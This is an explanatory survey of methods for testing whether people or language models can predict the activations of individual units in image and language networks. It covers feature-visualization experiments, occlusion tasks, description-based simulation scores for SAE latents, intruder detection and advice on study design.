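Researchers often ask people to predict the activation of a single unit in an image-recognition network. *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) introduced the usual test, in which people see pictures that illustrate what activates a unit, then say which of two new photographs activates it more. The best-known experiments used networks that are now old, so their scores do not describe current models. But they exposed problems with the test that anyone running a new study will face.

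### One trial, step by step

Borowski and colleagues used Inception V1, also called GoogLeNet, a network trained to label photographs from a large collection called ImageNet. Their units were channels, and a channel's activation on a photograph was its average over all positions in the picture. A trial worked as follows:

1. The researchers chose a unit.
2. They ran 50,000 photographs through the network and ranked them by the unit's activation.
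3. From the two ends of the ranking they took one photograph that activated the unit strongly and one that activated it very weakly. These were the *query images*.
4. They showed the participant nine other strongly activating images on one side of the screen and nine weakly activating ones on the other. These 18 *reference images* were the explanation.
5. The participant chose the query image that they thought activated the unit strongly, and rated their confidence from 1 to 3. There was no time limit.
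6. The screen showed which answer was right.

For the invented dog-face unit, the strong references would be nine dogs facing the camera, and the weak ones might be bicycles and bridges. The queries would be a tenth dog and, say, a plate of food. A participant could answer correctly without thinking that the unit responds to dog faces, because they only have to see which group each query resembles.

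The references were either photographs or synthetic images (feature visualizations), and some trials had no references. The query images were always photographs.

### Photographs and synthetic images as references

In the first experiment, ten people who knew about such networks answered questions about 45 units. They scored 92 per cent with photographs as references, 82 per cent with synthetic images and close to 50 per cent with no references. With photographs, they gave correct answers about 3.7 seconds faster on average and were more confident in them. Borowski and colleagues had included the photographs as a simple baseline for evaluating the synthetic images.

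The second experiment had 23 participants and 80 units. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues later repeated the comparison online to check that crowd workers gave similar results (*How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, 2021).

| Experiment | Participants | Photographs | Synthetic images |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, in the laboratory | 10 | 92% | 82% |
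| Second, in the laboratory | 23 | 91% | 72% |
| Repeat, online | 260 | 84% | 65% |

People scored higher with photographs than with synthetic images every time, by 10 to 19 points. Scores also depended on the number of reference images. In the second experiment, people who saw a single strongly activating image and no weakly activating ones scored 73 per cent if it was a photograph and 64 per cent if it was synthetic.

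Ten of the 23 participants in the second experiment were experts and 13 were lay people, and their scores did not differ significantly (p = 0.44). With groups this small, the experiment could have missed a moderate difference, but the result is plausible because matching pictures requires no knowledge of neural networks. Borowski and colleagues also found that units researchers had picked for their clear visualizations were at most slightly easier than randomly chosen ones.

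Some units were much harder than others. Easy ones tended to respond to clear shapes or parts of objects. For the hardest units, only four of ten people were right with one type of reference, but nine of ten were with the other. The references for these units looked too varied to suggest a common feature. Borowski and colleagues said they were often surprised when participants found the right answer, and could not explain how the participants had done it.

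Using photographs as queries may have given photographs an unfair advantage over synthetic images as explanations. Borowski and colleagues replied that people mostly want to know how a unit behaves on natural images, and that advocates of synthetic images had claimed they would show more precisely what a unit detects. This is a good defence of the test as a measure of prediction, but it does not establish that people who saw photographs knew what the unit detected. For example, photographs that activate a feather unit will mostly show birds, with beaks, claws and sky also in view. Someone who wrongly concludes that the unit responds to beaks will still correctly choose a photograph of a bird over one of a plate of food.

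### Predicting the effect of covering part of a photograph

Zimmermann and colleagues designed their main experiment to catch this kind of mistake. They took a photograph that strongly activated a unit and covered part of it with a plain square, 40 per cent as wide as the photograph. They tried every position to find where the square reduced the activation most and where it reduced it least. Participants saw both versions and had to say which activated the unit more.

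This form of counterfactual simulation is harder than the original task because the two queries are copies of the same photograph, each with a square hiding a different part. If the photograph shows a bird on a lawn, so do both copies, and overall resemblance to the references helps little. The participant has to know which part of the picture matters to the unit. Someone who believes that the feather unit responds to beaks will answer incorrectly when one square hides the beak and the other hides the wing.

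The researchers recruited 323 crowd workers and analysed 50 in each of five groups. Each group saw a different kind of reference:

| References | Correct |
|---|---|
| Synthetic images | 67% |
| Photographs, a mixture of both kinds, or photographs blurred except for the most important patch | 66–67% |
| None | 60% |

The paper's abstract gives 68 per cent for synthetic images. The references raised scores by only about 7 points, compared with about 40 for photographs in the original task. Synthetic images were supposed to be better at showing what causes an activation, but they had no clear advantage over the alternatives. Lack of effort by the crowd workers is unlikely to explain these results, because two of the researchers took the test and scored only 1 to 6 points higher.

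People with no references beat chance because some guesses about units in general are good ones. The researchers calculated the scores of four strategies that ignore the references:

- Choose the copy in which the centre of the picture is visible.
- Choose the copy in which the most prominent object is visible.
- Choose the copy in which the square hides the plainer area, such as blue sky.
- Choose the copy in which the square hides the area that people are less likely to look at, according to a model of human gaze.

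The second and third strategies did best, at 63 per cent each. For the second, three of the researchers each judged which object was most prominent, and their scores were averaged. Taking a majority vote instead raised the score to 70 per cent, more than the crowd workers averaged with any kind of reference. A vote among three people has an advantage over one person's answer, but the strategy still did surprisingly well for one that uses no information about the unit.

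People could score low even if they knew something about the units, because the square was a fixed size that could not always cover the relevant part neatly, and because the two copies of some photographs had similar activations. People tended to do better when the difference in activation was larger. Performance varied a great deal between units, from below chance on one to very high on a few.

### A later method for making synthetic images

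In *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* (2023), Fel, Boissin and colleagues introduced MACO, a different way to make synthetic images, and tested it on a version of the covering task. An image can be broken down into waves of light and dark. Older methods adjust both the strength and the position of each wave, and on large networks they often produce noisy pictures. MACO fixes the strengths at the average for real photographs and adjusts only the positions, which matter more to human recognition. The team reported results from 174 of the 191 people they recruited.

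Participants who saw MACO images did significantly better than those who saw older synthetic images or no images. The older images gave no significant improvement over no images. Fel and colleagues express the gains as changes in odds, the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. MACO multiplied the odds by about 2 in one version and 2.5 in another. At those rates, a person who scored 60 per cent without reference images would score 75 or 79 per cent with them.

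These units were in the output layer, where each one stands for a named class such as "peacock" or "broccoli". People who recognise a peacock in a picture know to look for a peacock, but units deeper inside a network may respond to things that have no name. The experiment also did not include photographs as references, so it does not show whether MACO images would work better than photographs.

In a pilot with 42 people, the square that reduced the activation the least was often on the background, and even people without references were right 83 per cent of the time. In the main experiment, the researchers therefore moved that square onto another object or another part of the same object.

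### Nine networks of different sizes

Individual units might be easier to predict in larger networks, which have more units and so might not need to use the same one for several unrelated features. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) tested this idea on nine networks in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*. The smallest network, GoogLeNet, had 6.8 million parameters, and the largest had 89 million. Some were trained on about a million images and others on 400 million. The researchers used the original task and collected more than 130,000 responses about 767 units.

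People scored about 80 per cent on every network when given photographs as references, and most of the differences between networks were not statistically significant. None of the newer networks was easier to predict than GoogLeNet, which was then almost ten years old, and the most recent designs were slightly harder. Networks that classified images more accurately or made decisions more like people's were no easier to predict. Photographs again helped more than synthetic images wherever the researchers tested both.

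How well people could predict a unit varied much more within a network than between networks. The researchers tried to identify the predictable units by how rarely they were active and by how sharply their activation was concentrated in one part of the picture, but neither property was reliable.

### Why extreme query images flatter a unit

For two of the nine networks, Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the test with less extreme queries. In the easy version, the strong query ranked just below the 180 photographs that activated the unit most, out of about 1.3 million. In the harder versions, it came from the 99th, 95th or 85th percentile of activations, and the weak query came from the corresponding percentiles at the low end. The references stayed the same.

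Scores dropped sharply when the queries moved to the 99th percentile, even though a photograph at that percentile still activates the unit more than 99 per cent of photographs do. People with synthetic references were close to chance there. With photographs as references, scores fell further at the 95th and 85th percentiles. Units that people predicted well in the easy version were not necessarily easy to predict in the harder ones.

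Part of the drop is simply what happens when two values get closer together. Suppose that activations follow a bell curve, and that a person estimates each photograph's activation with random errors of a fixed typical size. If they score 80 per cent on the easy pairs, their chance of being right on any other pair is

$$P=\Phi\!\left(0.84\times\frac{d}{7.2}\right)$$

Here $d$ is the gap between the two activations in standard deviations, and 7.2 is the gap for the easy pairs. $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $z$, so $\Phi(0.84)$ is 80 per cent. The scores below come from this formula, not from the experiment.

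| Query images | Gap $d$ | Calculated score |
|---|---|---|
| Easy version | 7.2 | 80% |
| 99th and 1st percentiles | 4.7 | 71% |
| 95th and 5th percentiles | 3.3 | 65% |
| 85th and 15th percentiles | 2.1 | 60% |
| Two photographs chosen at random | 1.1 on average | 55% |

This imaginary person has the same knowledge of the unit in every row. A falling score therefore doesn't prove that people misunderstood a unit, but a score of 80 per cent is hard to interpret unless the study also reports the gap between the images in each pair. Even the hardest pairs in the experiment were further apart than two random photographs usually are.

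Extreme queries also hide differences in content, because the references and the strong query come from the same tiny part of the ranking and tend to look alike. A unit might respond most to dog faces and somewhat less to the fronts of cars, and references that show only dogs would not reveal the response to cars. Zimmermann and colleagues argued that the harder queries were fair because the activations formed a single smooth hump, with no separate peak for the extreme images. This does not rule out a change in content, since the activations for dogs and cars could overlap enough to form a single hump.

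The theorem by Geirhos and colleagues also has least force at these extremes.

### Finding the answer by elimination

Some of Borowski and colleagues' participants mentioned a shortcut. If one query clearly resembled the weak references, they chose the other, whether or not they could see what the strong references had in common. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, measured how well people can do with this shortcut. They kept the weak references but replaced the strong ones with images from the middle of the ranking, which reveal almost nothing about what activates the unit.

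If people depended on the strong references, they should then have scored 50 per cent. They scored 60.0 per cent on one network, ResNet-50, and 53.6 per cent on another, ViT-B/32. Testing a group with no references would not have revealed this, because people need to see the weak references to work by elimination.

In the nine-network study, ResNet-50 scored 83 per cent and ViT-B/32 scored 80 per cent. Subtracting the control experiment's scores reverses the order, because ResNet-50 is 23 points above its baseline and ViT-B/32 is about 26 points above its own. Colin and colleagues conclude that raw scores from this task are not comparable between networks. That seems right, but the reversal is not good evidence that ViT-B/32 is easier to understand, because the gap between the networks is about three points both before and after subtraction, and the baselines come from different participants.

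Elimination is arguably a fair way to predict activations, because knowing what leaves a unit inactive is knowledge about the unit. It becomes a problem when researchers present the score as evidence that people know what the unit detects.

### Asking people where a unit responds

Colin and colleagues replaced the forced choice with a clicking task, so participants cannot answer by eliminating a wrong picture. They study nine photographs that strongly activate a unit, each with a heatmap of where the unit responds, and a synthetic image made with MACO. Then they click where they think the unit responds in a new photograph. In a second task, they describe the unit in words.

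The units were SAE latents from six image networks. Two of the networks were trained on labelled photographs. The other four were foundation models, which are trained on very large collections of images, with or without captions, so that people can adapt them to many uses. The researchers analysed about 13,400 responses from 377 people across both tasks.

To score a click, let $p$ be the share of points on the new photograph's heatmap that are cooler than the clicked point, and $p_\mu$ the share that are cooler than the heatmap's average. The score is

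$$s=\begin{cases}0.5\,\dfrac{p}{p_\mu} & \text{if } p<p_\mu\\[2ex] 0.5+0.5\,\dfrac{p-p_\mu}{1-p_\mu} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

A click scores 0 at the coolest point of the heatmap, 0.5 at a point of average heat and 1 at the hottest point. For example, if a unit responds to a small area, 80 per cent of the heatmap may be cooler than average. A click on a point hotter than 90 per cent of the others then scores 0.75.

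Someone who clicks at random has an expected score of $0.75-0.5p_\mu$, which is 0.35 in this example, rather than the 0.5 that Colin and colleagues treat as chance. A score of 0.5 is therefore not quite comparable to 50 per cent in a forced choice.

The typical score, multiplied by 100, was 86 for the larger network trained on labels and between 71 and 80 for the four foundation models of similar size, so the newer kind of network was again no easier to predict. Scores did not track how well a network classified images or marked out objects, though with only six networks a moderate relationship could go unnoticed.

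Networks whose units responded to small, well-defined areas had higher scores. Random clicking scores lower on such units, so the scoring rule does not explain this result. But the task may favour these units, because people have no obvious place to click when a unit responds to a whole scene. DINOv2, a foundation model, had the lowest score for clicks, yet people were more confident describing its units than those of any other network.

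The earlier studies tested channels or neurons. If some networks mix unrelated features in these units more than others do, the results may reflect that mixing rather than how understandable the features are. *Choosing the right basis for interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) compared neurons with the features that sparse autoencoders (SAEs) and similar methods extract, and found that testing only neurons can hide differences between networks. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) asked 16 non-experts to rate SAE latents and neurons without knowing which was which, and they rated the latents as more interpretable at every layer. But ratings are weaker evidence than predictions, as people's confidence about DINOv2 illustrates.

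### Choices for a new study

Which units to test depends on whether the researcher wants to make claims about typical units or about the units that influence a network's decisions, since a sample of one doesn't support claims about the other. For typical units, Zimmermann and colleagues picked a layer at random and then a unit within it. Picking from all units at once would have favoured the later layers, which usually have more of them. For influential units, one can follow the click study, in which Colin and colleagues took 559 photographs of different kinds of things and tested the three latents that mattered most to the network's answer on each.

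In a pilot, Colin and colleagues found that testing more units usually improves the estimate of a whole network's score more than collecting more answers about each unit. The nine-network study used about 84 units per network with 30 answers each, a sample calculated to be large enough to detect a 10-point difference between networks. Testing all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units this way would cost about $25,000, so researchers have also proposed automatic measures, such as the index in *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023).

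**How far apart the queries should be.** It is best to use several levels of difficulty and report each separately. One level should use random pairs, to show how well people can predict the unit on ordinary photographs. Another can use extreme pairs, to check that participants understand the task. If participants fail on those, harder pairs will add little. Within each level, different participants should see different photographs, so that the result does not depend on one lucky pair.

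Photographs are the sensible default for references, and any new kind of explanation should have to outperform them. If a study shows weak references, people may use them to answer by elimination, so the study needs a group whose strong references are uninformative, as well as a group with no references. Leaving out the weak references removes this way of answering, but it also takes away real information about the unit. In a covering or clicking task, the group without references is essential, since people may do well just by choosing the main object.

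Borowski and colleagues told participants the right answer after every trial, and lay people said this helped them find new strategies. Feedback on every trial suits a study of the best performance people can reach. In the covering experiment, Zimmermann and colleagues gave feedback only during practice, which is better for measuring what people can learn from the references alone. If feedback is given throughout, each person should see a unit only once, or they may learn about it from earlier answers.

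*Catch trials* test whether people are paying attention by asking questions with an obvious answer, such as a query identical to one of the references. In the first laboratory experiment, people failed only 2 of 180 catch trials. Inattention is a much greater problem online. In the nine-network study, 57,310 of 133,310 responses failed at least one quality check, though 10,570 of these failed only because the person had already taken part. The researchers also rejected people who rushed, took far too long or almost always chose the picture in the same position.

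These checks should not depend on the score the study measures. Fel and colleagues excluded 17 people who scored significantly below chance. Some may have misread the instructions and chosen the wrong picture on purpose. But a misleading explanation can also push scores below chance, and excluding those people would make the explanation look harmless.

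## Testing features that are described in words

In the image experiments, people looked at pictures and formed their own idea of what a unit detects. Researchers who study language models more often publish a sentence for each unit, such as "this latent responds to words about dogs". A person can read a sentence in seconds and search through a million of them. But somebody has to write each sentence, so the result of a prediction test depends on the writer as well as the unit.

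### Predicting activations from a description

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, introduced the standard procedure. They studied the neurons of GPT-2 XL, an older language model, and used the much larger GPT-4 both to write the descriptions and to test them. Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, a set of course notes, describe the steps:

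1. Run the network on 50,000 texts and find the 20 that activate the unit most.
2. Show these texts to a language model, the *explainer*, with the activation on each token (a word or piece of a word). The explainer writes a short description.
3. Give the description to a simulator, along with a text but not its activations. The simulator predicts the activation on each token.
4. Calculate the correlation between the predicted and true activations.

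A person can replace either language model. For example, suppose the description is "words about dogs" and the text is "The spaniel barked at the postman".

| | The | spaniel | barked | at | the | postman |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True activation | 0 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Predicted activation | 0 | 8 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Let $a_i$ be the true activation on token $i$ and $p_i$ the predicted one. Both rows have an average of 2, so $\bar a=\bar p=2$. The correlation is

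$$r=\frac{\sum_i (a_i-\bar a)(p_i-\bar p)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (a_i-\bar a)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (p_i-\bar p)^2}}=\frac{48}{\sqrt{66}\,\sqrt{56}}\approx 0.79$$

A correlation of 1 means the predictions rise and fall exactly in step with the activations, and 0 means there is no straight-line relationship. The simulator wrongly predicted a response to "barked" and missed "postman", but still scored 0.79 because it was right about "spaniel". If it had also predicted 0 for "spaniel", the score would have been −0.27. When a unit is active on few tokens, the score depends heavily on those tokens.

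Correlation also doesn't depend on the scale of the predictions. Doubling every prediction would leave the score at 0.79, so a high score means that the simulator can predict where the unit is more active, but not necessarily how active it is.

OpenAI's research summary, *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, reports that the team scored descriptions of all 307,200 neurons. The vast majority scored poorly. Just over 1,000 descriptions, about 0.3 per cent, scored at least 0.8, and most of the neurons they described were not very interesting.

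Predicting a number for every token takes a lot of compute. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) proposed tests for SAE latents that need less. Each latent is active in less than 0.01 per cent of contexts, so the simulator mainly has to predict whether it is active at all. In *detection*, the simulator uses the description to predict whether a whole text activates the latent. In *fuzzing*, it is given a text with some tokens marked and predicts whether the marked tokens are the ones that activate the latent. Comparing the two scores can show what is wrong with a description. If a latent responds to "bank" only in texts about rivers, the description "the word bank" may score well on fuzzing but badly on detection, because it identifies the right token but not the right context.

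### What a low score can mean

The simplest explanation for a low score is a bad description. In the spaniel example, the description "words about the post" would lead the simulator to predict activity only on "postman", and the correlation would be 0.13. A better description of the same unit could raise the score. OpenAI found that GPT-4 wrote worse descriptions than people did, and that scores rose when GPT-4 generated possible counterexamples and revised its descriptions based on the activations.

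The choice of examples also affects the description. Paulo and colleagues found that an explainer given only the strongest examples tends to write a concise description that fits them well but misses weaker ones. Examples from the whole range of activations can instead lead to a description too broad to be useful.

A unit may also have several meanings. The activation of 3 on "postman" could be noise, or the unit might respond strongly to dogs and weakly to occupations. If so, the 20 texts that activate it most strongly would all be about dogs and would give the explainer no examples of occupations. Given the text "The postman paid the baker", the simulator would then predict 0 for every token, even though the unit is active on two of them. The correlation would be undefined because the predictions do not vary. A longer description might cover both meanings, but a short sentence will not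 cover a unit with twenty meanings.

Atkinson and Feucht describe an attempt by Bills and colleagues to get around this problem. They searched one layer for directions that were easier to describe than its neurons. These directions scored 0.718 on average, compared with 0.147 for the neurons, which suggests that many low scores come from using neurons as the unit. However, the search adjusted each direction to raise its score, so the improvement partly reflects how they chose the directions.

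A third possibility is that the simulator made poor use of a good description. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) adapted the procedure to images by dividing each photograph into 16 patches and having a language model read a caption of each patch. They scored the same SAE with different versions of Gemma, a family of language models. The average score was 0.20 with the 2-billion-parameter version and 0.35 with the 12-billion-parameter version. In each case the same model wrote the descriptions and made the predictions, so the improvement could have come from either. To separate them, a researcher can keep the descriptions fixed and change the simulator.

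Finally, the unit may be easier to describe by its effects than by its inputs. Paulo and colleagues found a latent that made a language model produce words associated with reputation. The texts that activated it had no simple pattern, so a test based on inputs would underrate how interpretable it is.

### What a high score can hide

A description can score well because the test texts are too easy. A unit is rarely active on random text, so researchers often test on a mixture of random texts and the texts that activate the unit most strongly. Paulo and colleagues note that this saves money but introduces bias. If the texts that most strongly activate the dog unit all mention dogs, and the random texts rarely mention any animal, "words about animals" will score almost as well as "words about dogs".

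Recall and precision reveal this kind of error. *Recall* is the share of activating texts that fit the description, and *precision* is the share of texts fitting the description that activate the unit. "Words about animals" has high recall but low precision, because the unit doesn't activate on cats and horses. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) measured both for descriptions from the GPT-2 XL study. Even among the best-scored 0.6 per cent of neurons, precision was only 0.64 and recall 0.50.

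A narrow description can also have low precision if the unit is inactive on many of the texts that fit the description. Suppose one text in 1,000 mentions a dog, and the dog unit is active on only half of those texts, with no discernible pattern. A simulator reads "words about dogs" and must classify ten texts that activate the unit and ten random texts that do not. The chance that any of the ten random texts mentions a dog is about $10\times0.0005$, or 0.5 per cent. The description will therefore nearly always get a perfect score, although it is wrong about half of all texts that mention dogs.

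Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) devised a test for this problem in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*. They define a latent's *sensitivity* as the probability that it activates on texts similar to those known to activate it. To estimate this, they gave a language model 15 activating examples for each latent, asked for ten new texts of the same kind, and measured the share that activated the latent. They used no description of the latent, so bad wording could not cause a low result.

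Tian and colleagues applied the test to an SAE with about a million latents. Of the 1,347 latents whose descriptions scored at least 0.9 on the usual measure, 82 (about 6 per cent) had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, and 23 of those had 0.2 or less. The 6 per cent figure may not apply to the whole SAE, because they started with 10,000 latents and filtered out nearly 80 per cent, including any that were rarely active or depended on a long stretch of text.

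The new texts might have been bad imitations, so the researchers also ran a blind check. Annotators compared 62 of the texts that had failed to activate a latent with examples that had activated it. They rated 79 per cent of the failed texts "indistinguishable" from the examples, compared with 83 per cent of texts that did activate the latent. The latents may have been responding to something the annotators overlooked. This makes little difference to simulatability, because people who cannot see what separates the two groups cannot predict which texts will activate the latent.

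One known cause of low sensitivity is *absorption*, in which a specific latent activates in place of a general one on some inputs. *C²R* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a latent for words that start with S, which might not activate on "short" because another latent already represents that word. An accurate description of the general latent would have to list such exceptions. Larger SAEs have more specific latents, which may be why Tian and colleagues found lower sensitivity in them. Average sensitivity was 0.92 to 0.94 in SAEs with about 65,000 latents and 0.85 to 0.87 in those with a million.

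High scores can also come from networks that have learned nothing. In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, published in 2025, Heap and colleagues trained SAEs on language models with random weights. The descriptions of the resulting latents scored about as well as those from trained models. A random network still turns different words into different activations, so an SAE can find a latent that responds to "spaniel", and anyone who reads the description "the word spaniel" can predict when it activates. Such a latent is simulatable, but its score isn't evidence of what the network learned in training. A study that makes claims about training should run the same test on an untrained copy for comparison.

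Someone who can predict a unit's activations may still be unable to predict the effects of changing them. Bills and colleagues used a more direct test, in which they replaced the unit's true activations with the simulator's predictions and measured how much the network's output changed. The test was resource-intensive, so they mostly relied on correlation, which they considered a reasonable substitute. But Paulo and colleagues, citing *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, say that such scores do not accurately capture how well a description predicts the effects of an intervention.

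### People as raters and simulators

Most of these scores come from language models, so researchers have run a few studies to test people. In *Beyond Top Activations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) asked crowd workers whether a description such as "lizard" fitted a photograph, then correlated their answers with the unit's activations. Earlier crowd studies had shown people only the photographs that activated a unit most, which measures only recall, and Oikarinen and colleagues wanted to cover the whole range.

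Testing a description with human workers is expensive because most photographs have nothing to do with it. Having three people check every photograph for a single description would cost about $600. Mistakes are also a serious problem for rare concepts. The workers were wrong about 13 per cent of the time, so if one photograph in 1,000 shows a lizard, they will report about 130 lizards that are not there for every real one.

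The researchers reduced the cost by showing workers more of the photographs that activated the unit strongly and that an image model scored as a good match for the description. They then weighted the answers to correct for this uneven selection. To handle workers' mistakes, they combined several people's answers with an initial estimate of how likely the concept was to be present. For example, if a concept appears in 1 per cent of photographs and two of three workers say they see it, the probability that it is there is only about 6 per cent, although a majority vote would count it as present.

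They estimated that these methods reduced the cost of their study from $108,000 to $720, a factor of 150. The project page for the later version, *Beyond Top Activations* (2026), now gives a factor of about 40. The supplement to that version reports using three workers and 180 photographs per unit, with an expected error of 20 to 25 per cent in the estimated correlation. That may be accurate enough to compare methods over many units, but not to rank two units with similar scores.

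The best descriptions in the 2025 study were weighted mixtures of concepts, such as "3 × dog + 2 × cat". They outperformed sentences written by recent language models, perhaps because a mixture can describe a unit with several meanings.

Chiaburu and colleagues asked the same people to explain a latent and then simulate it. Participants saw five photographs that strongly activated the latent, each divided into 16 patches marked 0, 1 or 2 for low, medium or high activation. They wrote what they thought the latent responded to, then predicted the marks for ten new photographs. The survey took about 25 minutes on average, even though it covered only two latents, one for branches and one for water.

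| Latent | People's average correlation | Language model's correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Branches | 0.51 | 0.66 |
| Water | 0.63 | 0.88 |

Most participants correctly identified branches and water, so their main difficulty was applying the concept. A person may know that a latent responds to water but not whether a patch that is half water should be a 1 or a 2. One participant complained that they couldn't tell those two levels apart.

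The results probably overstate how easy the latents are to understand, because the researchers kept only 16 of the 21 people who began, excluding those whose descriptions of both latents were missing or very vague. Someone who looks at five photographs and writes "I don't know" may not be trying, or may find the latent hard to understand. A study should report the scores with and without such people.

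The researchers also compared people's scores with the language model's, photograph by photograph. They left out six of the 20 photographs because the latent was inactive everywhere in them, which makes a correlation impossible to calculate. The correlation was 0.62, but the sample was only 14 photographs and two latents, and the 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 0.13 to 0.87, so the agreement could be anything from slight to strong.

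### Measures that disagree with each other

The survey was part of a larger comparison of ways to evaluate SAEs. Chiaburu and colleagues calculated seven measures for 27 combinations of SAE, image network and photograph collection. Some described the SAE's structure, such as how many latents were active at once. Two measures, the correlation between predicted and true activations and a *monosemanticity score*, were meant to capture interpretability. The monosemanticity score is higher when the photographs that activate a latent resemble one another.

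Their abstract says that the established measures don't correlate with one another or with the prediction score. This is a little too strong, because three of the 21 pairs had correlations above 0.6 in absolute value. But all three pairs concerned the SAE's structure, and two of them correlated in the opposite direction from what theory predicts. The two interpretability measures did not correlate strongly with each other or with anything else.

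The disagreement can change a study's conclusion. For the final layer of one network, the monosemanticity score was higher for the original units than for the SAE's latents (0.060 against 0.050), but the prediction score was higher for the latents (0.35 against 0.28). Researchers who calculated only one score could report that the SAE had made the network harder or easier to interpret, depending on which score they chose. The survey was too small to show which measure better reflects what people can predict.

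### Agreement of 97 per cent and a correlation of 0.74

Jin and colleagues tested whether the language model GPT-5-mini could stand in for people in a detection task. Three annotators each studied 30 SAE latents. For each latent, they read 15 activating texts, wrote a description, and said which of 15 new texts would activate the latent. On average, 97.3 per cent of each person's 450 yes-or-no predictions matched the language model's. But when the researchers scored each latent, people's scores had an average correlation of only 0.74 with the language model's, ranging from 0.63 to 0.86 across annotators.

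Jin and colleagues do not discuss the gap, but simple arithmetic can explain it. The match rate is high partly because many of the texts are easy. In a sample test for a latent that responds to words for round shapes, nine of the 15 texts contain no such word, so any careful reader will answer "no" to them. Disagreement is more likely over a text such as the one about "the eleventh round" of a racing series, which uses "round" but not to describe a shape.

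The correlation, on the other hand, depends on how much the latents differ from one another. The average score for SAEs of this kind was about 0.92, or roughly 14 right answers out of 15, which leaves little room for differences. A match rate of 97.3 per cent means about 12 disagreements in 450 predictions, or 0.4 per latent. Whenever a person and the model disagree about a yes-or-no question, exactly one of them is right, so each disagreement moves their scores apart or together by one answer. If disagreements are independent and go either way equally often, the correlation between the two sets of scores is approximately

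$$r = 1-\frac{0.4}{2V}$$

where $V$ is the variance of the number of right answers per latent. If the standard deviation is 0.88 answers, $V$ is 0.77 and $r$ is 0.74, the figure in the study. If the latents differed much more, with a standard deviation of 3 answers, the same 12 disagreements would give a correlation of 0.98.

The two figures are compatible and measure different things. The match rate shows that GPT-5-mini usually makes the same prediction as a person on texts like these. The correlation is more relevant to finding out which latents people find hardest, and GPT-5-mini was less reliable for that purpose. A study with more difficult latents and more near misses among the texts would test both better.

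### Writing texts that should activate a latent

People can write their own texts instead of judging ones that a researcher has chosen. *Semantic Regexes* (Boggust, Ren and colleagues, 2025) used this task to compare descriptions in ordinary sentences with descriptions in a small formal language. The language has separate symbols for an exact piece of text, any form of a word (such as "expect", "expects" and "expected") and any member of a category (such as colours). Users can combine the symbols or restrict them to a context.

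Twenty-four AI experts read descriptions of 12 latents from GPT-2 Small. For each description, they wrote three phrases that should activate the latent and one near miss that should not. The score was the highest activation among the three phrases minus the activation on the near miss. To score well, a person has to know both what activates the latent and where it stops activating. This task is close to the original form of counterfactual simulation, in which people had to find a change that would alter the output.

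People did at least as well with the formal descriptions on 9 of the 12 latents, which is weak evidence of a general advantage. If the two kinds of description were equally good and there were no ties, the formal ones would still come out ahead on 9 or more latents 7 per cent of the time. The researchers picked latents for which both descriptions were accurate, so the comparison tests the wording, not how often each method finds the right concept.

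The individual mistakes are more informative. One latent responded to forms of "expected to". The ordinary description added that the phrase often indicates anticipation of future events, so one participant wrote a sentence about not knowing what "expected to" means as a near miss. The sentence activated the latent strongly, because the added detail was true of most examples but irrelevant to the latent. Another latent responded to times followed by "p.m.". Everyone who read the formal description included "p.m." in their phrases, but one person who read the ordinary description thought it meant any time in the evening.

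Short descriptions could mislead too. For a latent that responded to days of the week within full sentences, the formal description gave only the category. Many people wrote a single word, such as "Monday", which activated the latent only slightly. The wordier description led people to write longer phrases, which activated it more strongly.

The scoring rule is lenient because it uses only the best of the three phrases. Someone who writes one good phrase and two that fail gets the same score as someone who writes three good ones. Averaging the three activations would be a stricter test, although Boggust and colleagues chose the maximum to allow for accidents in how the network splits words into tokens. The study also had no group without descriptions, but such a group would probably have scored near zero, since it would have had almost no information about the feature.

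### Finding the example that does not belong

A researcher can also test a unit without a description. In *intruder detection*, a person sees several examples that activate the unit and one that does not, and has to pick out the one that does not. With five examples, guessing is right 20 per cent of the time. The task is easy if the four activating sentences are about dogs and the fifth is about income tax, but if the four have nothing in common, nobody can do better than guess.

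Chang and colleagues introduced a version of this task in *Reading Tea Leaves* (2009) to evaluate topic models, which are programs that sort the words in a collection of documents into themes. People saw the most probable words of one theme mixed with a word from elsewhere, and had to pick the word that didn't belong. Models that were better at predicting unseen documents sometimes had themes that made less sense to people, an early sign that an automatic measure could be a poor substitute for a human test. In *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations* (2025), Paulo and Belrose adapted the task to SAE latents, using pieces of text instead of single words.

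Without a description, a low score can't result from a badly worded or inaccurate one. People also don't need a word for what the examples share. For instance, they may recognise a certain sarcastic tone that they would struggle to define. The forced choice between images has the same advantages.

The task has its own limitations. People will easily find the intruder for a latent that responds to only half of all sentences about dogs, because every activating example is about dogs and the intruder probably is not. They can also find it for latents from an untrained network. They may find the intruder by a property that the latent ignores. If a latent responds to the word "the" in sentences about dogs, people will notice the dogs and choose correctly without noticing "the".

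The result of an intruder test depends partly on how the researcher selects the examples. If they all come from the unit's strongest activations, a second, weaker meaning will stay hidden. Examples drawn from the whole range might include two sentences about dogs, two about postmen and one about tax. People would then struggle to pick the intruder, which would correctly show that the unit has no single meaning. The intruder should sometimes be similar to the examples, such as a sentence about wolves among sentences about dogs, because an unrelated one tests little more than whether the examples share a topic.

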